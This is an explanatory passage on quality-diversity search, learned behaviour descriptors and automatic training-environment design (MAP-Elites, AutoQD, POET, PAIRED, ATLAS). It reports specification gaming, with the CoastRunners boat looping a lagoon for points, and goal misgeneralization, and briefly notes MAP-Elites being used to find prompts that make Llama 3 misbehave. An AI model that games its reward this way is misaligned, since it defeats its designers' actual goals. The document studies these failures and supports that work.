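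Some recent systems replace the hand-written measure of difference with a model's judgement. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) searches for varied recommendations, such as companies that a firm might acquire, and gives a written reason for each. The system compares every new suggestion with the three most similar entries in its archive, and a language model judges whether it is really different from them. If so, the system adds it to the archive; otherwise, the suggestion replaces its nearest neighbour only if it is judged to be better. The designer no longer has to list the features that make two recommendations different, but has to rely on the model's judgement, which the grey patterns in the Picbreeder replication give some reason to doubt. Replacing a similar entry with a better one is a feature of quality-diversity search, whose best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the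 best solution it finds of each kind.

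## MAP-Elites: many robot gaits and a choice made afterwards

Novelty search rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new, even if it got there by falling. Quality-diversity search also scores how good each behaviour is, but compares it only with similar behaviours, so a crawling gait competes with other crawling gaits and not with running. It returns its whole collection of behaviours instead of stopping at the first success. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) describes the aim as finding the best possible performance in every region of behaviour space, with all regions equally important.

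### Filling a grid

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out how MAP-Elites works. The designer picks a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few dimensions of variation, such as its height and weight. These dimensions make up the behaviour descriptor, even when they describe a body and not a behaviour. Dividing each dimension into ranges produces a grid, which serves as the archive, and the algorithm looks for the fastest robot in each cell:

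1. Generate some random candidates, measure the performance and descriptor of each, and put each one in its cell. If several land in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its occupant with a small random change.
3. Measure the copy's performance and descriptor. It may belong in a different cell from its parent.
4. If that cell is empty or the copy outperforms the occupant, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
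5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the computing budget runs out.

Suppose a designer sorts robots into three heights (short, medium, tall) and two weights (light, heavy), which makes six cells. The first six candidates might go as follows:

| Candidate | Origin | Type | Speed (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random | short, heavy | 0.2 | fills an empty cell |
| 2 | random | medium, heavy | 0.5 | fills an empty cell |
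| 3 | copy of 2 | medium, heavy | 0.4 | discarded |
| 4 | copy of 1 | short, light | 0.3 | fills an empty cell |
| 5 | copy of 4 | medium, light | 0.6 | fills an empty cell |
| 6 | copy of 5 | medium, heavy | 0.7 | replaces 2 |

Candidate 4 is slower than candidate 2, so a search for speed alone would probably have dropped it. MAP-Elites keeps it because it is the only short, light robot, and two copies later its line produces the fastest robot. Mouret and Clune found the same pattern in real runs, where the lineages of four randomly chosen winners passed through many different parts of the grid.

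Researchers measure such archives in two ways. Coverage is the share of fillable cells that a run has filled, here 4 out of 6 if tall robots are possible. The QD score adds up the best quality in every filled cell. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, write it as a sum over the cells c, where f is the quality of a solution θ:

QD score = Σ max{ f(θ) : the descriptor of θ lies in c }

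The example archive has a QD score of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.8. An archive of six robots that each moved at 0.3 m/s would also score 1.8, with full coverage but no fast robot. Archives with the same QD score can therefore be useful for very different purposes.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". The grid sorted the networks by total connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites covered more of the grid than random sampling, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and an earlier quality-diversity method. It also found the best single network, even though the ordinary algorithm was the only one searching solely for that. Mouret and Clune think the task was deceptive, which would explain why variety helped. They called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo its experiments.

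### The robot that loses a leg

A damaged robot usually has to diagnose the fault and then follow a recovery plan its engineers wrote in advance. This fails when the diagnosis is wrong or nobody foresaw the damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues instead gave a six-legged robot a large archive of gaits to try.

The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers define its gait by setting the size and timing of the joint movements. The behaviour descriptor is the proportion of time that each of the six legs touches the ground. Cully and colleagues rounded each proportion to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. They measured performance as the distance the robot moved forward in five seconds.

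MAP-Elites filled this grid using a simulation of the undamaged robot. It took 40 million simulated trials and about two weeks on one 16-core computer, and found roughly 13,000 gaits. One corner of the grid was for gaits that move the robot forward without any leg touching the ground. Clune (2023), in the talk *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, recalled that the team thought this impossible and suspected a bug when a score appeared there, but the search had found such a gait. If the designers had asked for a single best gait, an oddity like this could have been the entire result, whereas in the archive it fills only one cell.

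When the real robot's performance drops, it works through the following procedure:

1. Take the simulated speeds in the archive as predictions, with low confidence.
2. Try the gait with the best combination of high predicted speed and uncertainty, and measure how far it goes using the on-board camera.
3. Correct the prediction for that gait, and correct the predictions for similar gaits by a smaller amount.
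4. Stop when the best gait so far reaches 90 percent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait, or after 20 trials.

A statistical model called a Gaussian process makes the corrections. After a single trial, and ignoring measurement noise, its rule is simple:

new prediction = simulated speed + s × (measured speed − simulated speed of the gait tried)

The similarity s is 1 for the gait that the robot tried and close to 0 for a gait with very different leg contacts. For example, a robot that has lost a leg might try a gait with a simulated speed of 0.40 m/s but reach only 0.10. For a similar gait with a simulated speed of 0.38 and s = 0.8, the prediction falls to 0.38 − 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.14. For a very different gait with a simulated speed of 0.30 and s = 0.1, it falls only to 0.27, so the robot tries that one next and skips the gaits similar to the first. If the second gait reaches 0.25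 m/s and no prediction is above 0.27, the robot stops, because 0.25 is more than 90 percent of 0.27.

Cully and colleagues tested six conditions on the physical robot. They built eight archives independently and ran the procedure five times with each, so every row below gives the median of 40 runs. They compared the results with a classic hand-designed gait in which two sets of three legs take turns.

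| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found by trial and error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot needed a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials. The slowest 5 percent of runs took more than 134 seconds, slightly over the two minutes claimed in the paper.

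A gait that nobody designed for a damaged robot is easy to beat. In a harder comparison, run in simulation, each method had 17 trials on a robot missing one leg. The full procedure reached 0.26 m/s, while two established learning methods that adjusted the 36 numbers directly reached 0.04 and 0.02 m/s. Trying gaits from the archive at random reached 0.21 m/s, so most of the benefit came from having the archive, and choosing the trials well added the rest.

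The choice of descriptor mattered surprisingly little. Cully and colleagues replaced leg contact with ten other descriptors, including energy use, body tilt and the force on each leg. After 17 trials, the median speed was never more than 17 percent below the median with the original descriptor. Picking six measurements at random from a list of 63 reduced speed by only about 4 percent. This is encouraging because Kistemaker and Whiteson found that a poor descriptor could ruin novelty search. But the random choices came from a list of things roboticists already thought worth measuring about walking, and the performance measure kept the search aimed at speed with every descriptor.

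### What the designer can put off

The designers postponed the choice of gait and did not have to list the ways the robot might break or write a plan for each. They still supplied an accurate simulation, the descriptor and the threshold that triggers a new search for a gait. They also defined success, using forward speed both to fill the archive and to judge the recovery.

A second experiment also postponed part of the definition of success. A robot arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin. The descriptor was the final position of the gripper, and the score used to build the archive favoured postures that bent all the joints by similar amounts. Neither involved the bin. The designers specified the bin's location only after the arm was damaged, and the distance from the gripper to the bin then became the score. The same archive could therefore be used for a bin anywhere within the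 arm's reach.

Cully and colleagues damaged the arm in 14 ways. In 12 of them, every run brought the gripper within 5 cm of the bin's centre. In the other two, only 60 and 80 percent of runs did, because the archive did not contain the postures that would have worked. Cully and colleagues attribute this to the descriptor, which recorded where the gripper ended up but not how the arm was bent. A designer can choose between behaviours afterwards only if the archive contains the right ones, which depends on the dimensions the designer chose at the start.

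Putting off a decision is most useful when the designer would otherwise have to guess a number. In earlier work on simulated soft robots, evolution rarely used a stiff, bone-like material, although the researchers wanted designs that did. Mouret and Clune point out that a reward for bone might have produced robots with far too much of it, and nobody knew the right amount. They made the amount of bone a dimension of the grid instead. MAP-Elites then looks for the fastest robot at each level of bone, so the researchers can see how bone affects speed before deciding how much they want.

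CoastRunners shows how far this could help with specification gaming. Suppose OpenAI's researchers had sorted their boats by how much of the course each one completed. The boat circling in the lagoon would have filled one cell, and a boat that finished the race would have filled another, however low its score. The researchers could then have picked the finisher from the archive. But they would have had to think of that dimension beforehand, and if they had suspected that a high score might not mean finishing, they could have rewarded finishing directly, at least as part of the score. An archive protects against a wrong score only along the dimensions that somebody thought to include. Within each cell, the search still maximises the score as written, so a flaw in the simulation or the performance measure can spoil every cell.

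The designer also cannot include every dimension that might matter, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With five ranges per dimension, 6 dimensions give 15,625 cells and 12 give about 244 million. Some archives fix the number of cells instead, but Hedayatian and Nikolaidis point out that the cells then become so large that a small change to a solution rarely reaches a new one. Dimensions that have little to do with performance cause another problem. Pugh and colleagues call a descriptor aligned when finding new behaviours also tends to lead to better ones, as with final positions in a maze. A robot's number of legs is not aligned with how well it walks, yet a designer may want to see walkers with different numbers of legs. On a sufficiently deceptive task, an unaligned descriptor can keep the search from finding the best solutions. Pugh and colleagues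 report some success using several descriptors in the same search, so that one can supply the stepping stones and another the variety the designer wants.

Go-Explore uses an archive to explore. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past several hazards before earning any points, and in Pitfall almost everything a beginner does loses points, so learning agents ended up standing still. Go-Explore stores the situations it has reached, returns to one and explores from there. Clune reports that it solved all the remaining unsolved Atari games. People still had to decide how to group game states into cells, for example by shrinking the screen image until similar scenes look the same. Cells that are too coarse merge situations that need different actions, while cells that are too fine fill the archive with near-copies. MAP-Elites is also used outside robotics. Mouret's web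 page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists its use at Meta, to find prompts that make the Llama 3 language model misbehave, and in AlphaEvolve, Google's system for discovering new mathematics.

### Learning the descriptor without people

*Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) notes that in most quality-diversity work, researchers choose the descriptor by hand for each task. The paper introduced AURORA, which learns the descriptor from the robot's own data. AURORA trains an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The first network compresses an observation into a few numbers, which become the descriptor, and the second tries to reconstruct the observation from them. As the archive grows, AURORA retrains the autoencoder on the new data. One common version compresses only the last state of each trial, and a later variant, LSTM-AURORA,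 compresses the sequence of states.

AURORA assumes that whatever helps to reconstruct a state also describes the behaviour that led to it. This can fail, for example, when a camera image contains a moving shadow. The autoencoder then has to use some of its few numbers to encode the shadow, and the archive may fill up with robots that differ mainly in the shadows around them.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start from the policy's whole pattern of activity. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each state s and takes each action a there, with earlier steps counting slightly more:

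ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …]

Here Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and γ is a number just below 1 (0.999 in the experiments). If the agent can observe the full state, each policy has its own occupancy measure under standard assumptions, so the measure leaves out nothing about the behaviour. It is much too large to use as a descriptor, so AutoQD compresses it:

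1. Run the policy five times and feed every state and action it produced into 100 randomly chosen cosine functions.
2. Average the results, again giving earlier steps slightly more weight. This describes the policy by 100 numbers. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that, with enough runs and enough functions, the distance between two policies' numbers closely approximates a standard measure of the distance between their occupancy measures.
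3. Find the few directions in which the policies in the archive differ most, with high-scoring policies counting for more. The main experiments used four.
4. Use a policy's position along these four directions as its descriptor, continue the quality-diversity search, and recalculate the directions from time to time as the archive grows.

The tests used six simulated bodies, including a four-legged "ant", a swimmer and several two-legged walkers. Each had to move forward. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with AURORA, LSTM-AURORA and a search with hand-designed descriptors (foot contacts for every body except the swimmer). All four methods used the same search algorithm, a successor to MAP-Elites. The table gives QD scores in units of 10,000, averaged over three runs.

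| Body | AutoQD | Hand-designed | AURORA | LSTM-AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 | 182.6 | 5.6 | 19.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 10.3 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 13.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis calculated these scores by sorting every method's policies into a grid based on the hand-designed descriptors. AutoQD therefore did better at covering the differences experts had named than a search that targeted them. Part of this lead probably comes from archive size. Every search divided each dimension into ten ranges, so a descriptor with one number for each of two feet allowed at most 100 policies, while AutoQD's four numbers allowed 10,000. The scoring grid was finer, and in BipedalWalker AutoQD filled 332 of its cells, compared with 89 for the hand-designed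 search. Archive size cannot explain the result for the ant, because its four feet gave both searches equally large archives.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct policies a collection contains. AutoQD scored highest on four bodies, but AURORA beat it on HalfCheetah and the hand-designed descriptors beat it on Walker2d. The Vendi score may favour the kinds of difference that AutoQD measures, because both used the same kind of cosine-based description, though the score used a separate and larger set of functions.

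The two losses show what that idea can miss. Many of the HalfCheetah policies slid close to the ground with small, rapid joint movements. They were slow, with an average reward of 903 against 2,526 for the hand-designed search, and differed mainly in the speed and frequency of those movements. In Walker2d, AutoQD produced many variations on moving the feet, but no policy that took large steps using the upper and lower joints together. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suspect that the search settled early on stable, easily found ways of moving. With only four directions, the descriptor then recorded little besides variations on these.

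Whether such differences matter depends on who or what is choosing from the archive. The damaged robot can choose without interpreting the dimensions, as long as similar gaits sit close together so that one failed trial can rule out others. A learned descriptor could arrange gaits this way just as well as leg contact. When Hedayatian and Nikolaidis changed the friction or the robot's mass in BipedalWalker, the best policy from AutoQD's archive also did better overall across the range of changes than the best policies from the other methods.

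A person looking through an archive also needs to know what its descriptors mean. With leg contact as the descriptor, an engineer whose robot has lost its middle-left leg can go straight to the gaits that hardly use that leg. AutoQD's directions have no labels like "leg contact". Hedayatian and Nikolaidis acknowledge that the directions may not match simple differences that a person would name, and they had to choose their own examples partly by eye. They took the best-performing fifth of each archive, had a program pick ten policies that were far apart, then watched those ten and kept the ones that looked most different.

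AutoQD removes the hand-written descriptor, but people still write the reward, the simulation and the list of state variables given to the cosine functions. None of these shows which differences a particular user would notice or want. An owner might care whether a robot's gait is quiet or whether it frightens the dog, and a descriptor built from joint angles will separate such gaits only by accident. Information about what users notice and want has to come from people, and Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF) obtains it by asking them which behaviours look alike.

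## POET and PAIRED: training environments the designer does not write

The searches described so far ran in settings people had chosen, such as one particular maze or a flat floor. That choice is also part of the specification, because a policy learns only from the situations it trains in. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to run to that corner and keep doing so when the cheese is somewhere else, even though the reward function is correct.

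Choosing training situations by hand is difficult. For a robot that picks objects out of warehouse bins, the objects are stacked in many different ways, and the designer may not know which arrangements are typical. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) and PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) generate training environments automatically and adjust them to the agents' current abilities.

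### Obstacle courses that grow with the walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested POET on a simulated two-legged walker that crosses a two-dimensional obstacle course. Four motors drive its hips and knees, and ten rangefinders detect the terrain. At each time step it earns:

reward = 130 × distance moved forward − 5 × change in the body's tilt − 0.00035 × motor torque

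The walker loses 100 points if it falls, and the attempt ends. It solves a course if it reaches the far end with at least 230 points, a threshold that Wang and colleagues chose because it requires reasonably efficient walking.

POET maintains up to 20 courses, each paired with its own neural network. It starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats these steps, some of them only at intervals:

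1. Train each network on its own course. The experiments used evolution strategies, a method that tries 512 random variations of a network and shifts its connection strengths towards the better ones.
2. Copy some of the courses on which the walker scores at least 200, and randomly change the copies, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps.
3. Discard every copy on which the walker scores below 50 or above 300. If too many remain, give priority to novel courses and to those with lower scores.
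4. Try each walker on the other courses. If it beats a course's own walker, it takes over that course.
5. When there are more than 20 courses, remove the oldest.

Step 3 applies a minimal criterion to problems instead of solutions. A course where the agent scores below 50 is probably too hard to learn from, and one where it scores above 300 is too easy to teach much.

Step 4 lets a skill learned on one course help on another. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle forward without standing up. At iteration 400, POET copied the course and added small stumps, where the shuffling walker stumbled until it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, this upright walker replaced the shuffling one on the flat course. With the same amount of training, the upright gait scored 349 on flat ground and the shuffle scored 309. When Wang and colleagues switched off transfers and trained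 the shuffling walker for 3,000 iterations, it never learned to stand.

### Training directly on the hard courses

Wang and colleagues then trained new networks directly on each of five difficult courses that POET had created and solved. They used the same training method and made five runs per course.

| Course | Best score from direct training (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
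| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

The directly trained walkers typically moved forward to the first serious obstacle and stopped. This is another example of deception. A walker that starts trying to jump will mostly fall and lose 100 points, so its score drops before it can improve. POET's walkers had learned on smaller gaps and stumps, where an attempt was more likely to succeed.

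As in the Picbreeder experiment, the choice of targets favours one method, because the researchers picked courses that POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee a solution to any particular course chosen in advance. They also tried a stronger alternative, a curriculum that started on flat ground and raised the obstacles in small steps towards the target course, with as much training as POET had used on the target and all its ancestors. It often solved the easiest of three classes of POET courses but fell well short on the other two. POET itself solved no course in the hardest class when transfers were switched off. Useful stepping stones therefore seem to include courses that are not on a direct path to the target.

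POET removed the need to write a sequence of training courses, but people still wrote the reward formula, the thresholds and the list of obstacle types. Each obstacle type had a maximum size, so the courses could not get harder forever. Wang and colleagues left generating new reward functions to future work. In the follow-up *Enhanced POET* (2020), the same group acknowledges that the original system had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation. POET also produces specialist policies, each trained for its own course, whereas a designer often wants a single policy that can cope with unfamiliar courses.

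### Why the hardest environment is the wrong one

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) set out to train such a policy in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They define unsupervised environment design as the problem of turning an incomplete description of an environment into training environments that suit the current policy. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses their values. A level is a complete set of these values.

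The simplest algorithm, domain randomisation, picks the values at random. Randomly scattered blocks rarely form anything maze-like, so the agent gets little practice at finding its way through a maze. Another approach trains a second program, an adversary, to build levels that minimise the agent's score. The adversary can do this perfectly by walling off the goal, but the agent learns nothing from an unsolvable maze.

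Dennis and colleagues replace the agent's score with its regret, which is the gap between the best score achievable on a level and the score the policy obtains there. If U(π, θ) is the average score of policy π on level θ, then:

regret(π, θ) = U(best policy for θ, θ) − U(π, θ)

In their mazes, an agent that reaches the goal on step M of at most T steps earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and one that never reaches it earns 0. Suppose T is 250 and the agent can so far solve only an open room:

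| Level | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, goal 10 steps away | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Short detour, 25 steps | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Winding maze, 100 steps | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the agent's score does equally well with the detour and the walled-off goal while the agent fails both. Once the agent occasionally solves the detour, the walled-off goal becomes the better choice. An adversary that maximises regret picks the detour, the easiest level the agent cannot yet solve. Once the agent has learned it, the winding maze has the highest regret. The levels therefore get harder as the agent improves, without anyone writing a curriculum.

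In the thesis on specification, Dennis interprets these objectives as claims about the agent, not the world. Preparing for the worst case is like telling the agent that the world is one of the worst for its policy. Minimising the largest regret is like telling it that its policy is likely to incur a high loss. People make such claims to save effort. For example, a warning that a driver probably can't repair an engine is useful even if it doesn't explain how the engine works. Similarly, a designer can ask for robustness to a complicated feature of the world without describing how that feature varies.

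### PAIRED's three agents

Regret depends on the best possible score, which is usually unknown. PAIRED estimates it with a second agent. The agent that the designer wants to train is the protagonist, the second one is the antagonist, and the adversary builds levels for both. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The adversary places the agent's starting point, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid of 13 by 13 squares.
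2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Training changes the adversary and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents score 0 and the adversary gets no reward. It gets a reward only when the antagonist solves a maze better than the protagonist does, which shows that the maze is solvable.

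Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches a point where the protagonist cannot improve by changing its policy, and the adversary and antagonist cannot improve even by changing theirs together, then the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy, one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. They caution that systems of several learning agents do not always reach such a point.

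The researchers tested the trained agents in mazes that people had designed and that the agents had never seen. An agent could see only a five-by-five patch of squares. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts in two of the hardest tests, with ten attempts by each of five independently trained agents.

| Training levels | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case adversary | 10 | 0 |
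| PAIRED | 40 | 18 |

PAIRED's agents still failed most of the time, but they learned something about mazes without anyone defining a maze for them. All three methods did well on simpler tests with scattered blocks, although the worst-case agents did noticeably worse with 50 blocks.

The results depended heavily on how the adversary built mazes. In a version where it went through the grid square by square and decided what to put in each, the longest routes the agents could solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary working this way produces mostly impossible mazes, so neither agent starts learning and the adversary has no regret to learn from. They also used a separate set of hand-designed mazes to choose the training settings. Some of the designer's work had therefore moved from drawing training mazes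 to designing the adversary and the tests.

A second experiment used a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The adversary could apply extra torque to the robot's joints, with a strength that rose from 10 to 100 percent of the robot's own over the first 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the worst-case adversary made hopping impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible without any such limit. Robots trained with PAIRED also performed better when Dennis and colleagues changed the mass and friction.

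### When low regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues also prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that three conditions hold:

- All successes score between S_min and S_max, and all failures score between F_min and F_max, which is lower than S_min.
- The gap between the two ranges, S_min − F_max, is larger than the width of either range.
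- At least one policy succeeds on every solvable level.

The proof uses the gap C = S_min − F_max, which is larger than the width of either the success range or the failure range. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level falls short of the best score by at most the width of the success range on solvable levels and the width of the failure range on unsolvable ones, so its largest regret is below C. A policy that fails on some solvable level scores at most F_max there, while the best policy scores at least S_min, so its regret is at least C. The policy that minimizes the largest regret must therefore succeed on every solvable level.

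The thesis gives an example in which successes score 75 to 100 and failures −1 to 0. The ranges are 25 points and 1 point wide, and the gap is 75. A policy that always succeeds where it can has a regret of at most 25, and one that misses a possible success has a regret of at least 75. Consider two policies and two levels, the second of which is unsolvable:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Worst score | Largest regret |
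|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Minimax regret selects policy B, while training for the worst case selects policy A, which never succeeds but scores one point higher than B on an unsolvable level.

Maximising the average score can also favour a policy that fails on a solvable level. Suppose a steady policy scores 75 on each of five levels, while five risky policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on a different fifth one. If all levels are equally likely, each risky policy averages 80 and beats the steady one. Changing the mix of levels doesn't help, because at least one risky policy will always average 80 or more. The steady policy's largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each risky policy. However, this comparison assumes that an agent cannot choose a risky policy at random for each attempt. If it could, it would average 80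 on every level and have a regret of 20, but it would still fail one time in five. In that case, the theorem guarantees a good average score on each level, which is weaker than success at every attempt.

The guarantee also breaks down when success is a matter of degree. The maze experiments did not meet the second condition, because successes there score anywhere from 0.1 to nearly 1 and failures score 0. The success range is about 0.9 wide, while the gap is only 0.1. Consider a thorough agent that searches the whole grid and needs 200 steps in any maze, and a hasty agent that takes the shortest route in easy mazes but gives up in winding ones:

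| | Open room (best 0.96) | Winding maze (best 0.64) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough agent | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Hasty agent | 0.96 | 0 | 0.64 |

Minimax regret selects the hasty agent, although the thorough one always reaches the goal. Reducing the time penalty from 0.9 to 0.4 would restore the guarantee, because successes would then score between 0.6 and 1, well above 0. The designer can make that correction only after deciding that reaching the goal matters more than speed. When the task is to clean a kitchen, which can be more or less clean, there may be no natural point at which to separate success from failure.

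### The reward still has to be right

Regret measures how far a policy falls short according to the reward function, so if the reward function is faulty, the measure is too. If a PAIRED adversary designed courses for CoastRunners, it would favour ones where the boat was missing points, including those with lagoons the boat had not yet learned to exploit. Training would make the boat better at the wrong task in a wider range of places. These methods can reduce specification error that comes from poorly chosen environments, but they still require a way to recognise success.

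The mouse and cheese example shows what these methods can do when the reward is right. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, and ordinary training may never correct so small a loss. An adversary that maximises regret will keep building mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that approximately minimising the largest regret rules out this kind of mistake, while approximately maximising the average score does not. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels but still failed in some cases.

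Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a reliable reward for the true goal in those rare mazes, and that in practice reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. A designer is unlikely to have checked how the reward function scores a situation they never thought about, and a regret-maximising adversary may well send the agent there.

### Estimating regret without knowing the best score

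PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well its antagonist performs. If neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can solve a level, the estimated regret is zero, even if a better agent could solve it. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a lack of learning signal for the antagonist as a source of bad estimates. Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the antagonist with populations of agents, but this worked less well than the original method.

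Many later methods have no antagonist and instead generate random levels, store those with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. One common estimate, Maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the agent's predicted score from the highest score it has achieved on the level. Another, positive value loss, measures how much better the agent did than it predicted, ignoring the moments when it did worse. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that neither estimate suits very hard levels. An agent that has never solved a level has no high score to compare with, and agents tend to do worse than they predicted on hard levels.

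Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked both estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The estimates tended to follow the agent's success rate instead of picking out the levels it could sometimes solve. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues propose a simpler score, called learnability:

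learnability = p × (1 − p)

The score is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. It is 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves, 0.09 at a success rate of 90 percent, and highest at 50 percent, where it is 0.25. Training on high-scoring levels produced more robust agents than the existing methods in all four domains tested. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same score.

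In the navigation task, a close approximation of true regret worked as well as learnability when Rutherford and colleagues used only levels known to be solvable, but it did badly once they included unsolvable ones. Learnability avoids that difficulty, but it works only when each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, so it depends on a success test even more directly than regret does.

Learnability also has trouble with rare, complicated levels. Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to the mazes. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few it must fetch the key first. Agents trained with learnability did poorly on test mazes that required the key. Mead and colleagues did better with a new estimate that measures how far an attempt fell short of the agent's most optimistic prediction along the way. Because optimistic predictions can make an impossible maze look promising,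 the researchers give a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved. That rule also discards solvable mazes that are still too hard. In larger mazes, where random generation seldom makes the key necessary, their best results came from a trained generator that builds only the parts the agent can see. It took about four times as long to train.

Even with a perfect estimate of regret, the adversary can keep choosing levels where the agent has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with the goal at one end of the crossbar, where the agent cannot see which end it is. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Guessing averages 0, but a policy that suited the level would earn 1, so the regret is 1 and training cannot reduce it. In ordinary mazes the agent can earn at most 0.9,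 so its regret there is at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the others. The paper proposes fixing the agent's behaviour in the T-mazes and then minimising regret over the remaining levels, repeating this until none are left.

### Generating the task as well as the level

All of these methods vary the level but keep the task the same. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATLAS, which generates both. Its levels are small grids of rooms with doors, keys, balls and coloured squares. Each task is a reward machine, a diagram of stages connected by events. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine moves to its second stage when the agent is in front of a ball, then gives a reward of 1 when the agent is in front of a red square.

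When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues paired random tasks with random levels, only 2.7 percent of the pairs were solvable, since a task might involve a red door in a level with no doors. Their method, ATLAS, estimates the agent's regret on each pair with Maximum Monte Carlo and stores the pairs with the highest estimates. One version also alters stored pairs, for example by adding a room to the level or a stage to the task. By the end of training, nearly all the stored pairs were solvable. On 150 hand-designed problems, agents trained with ATLAS did far better than agents trained on random pairs, which learned almost nothing.

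The researchers removed most of this advantage with a much simpler change, restricting tasks to objects present in the level. With this restriction, 83.4 percent of random pairs were solvable, and random training matched ATLAS at about 92 percent on the test problems. So in these experiments ATLAS mainly saved the designer from working out which tasks make sense in which levels. This was easy to do by hand for coloured balls and doors, but may not be in a more complicated world.

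ATLAS also generates a success test for each task, which POET and PAIRED do not. It can do so because people defined the events it builds tasks from (being in front of an object, carrying one, or seeing two objects side by side) and wrote the program that detects them. Systems that use language models to invent tasks are not restricted to such a list, but they still need a way to decide whether the agent has succeeded. The BASALT contest set Minecraft tasks such as building a house that suits the village around it. No simple event marks success in such a task, so the organisers asked people to judge the results.

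## BASALT: Minecraft tasks judged by people instead of a reward function

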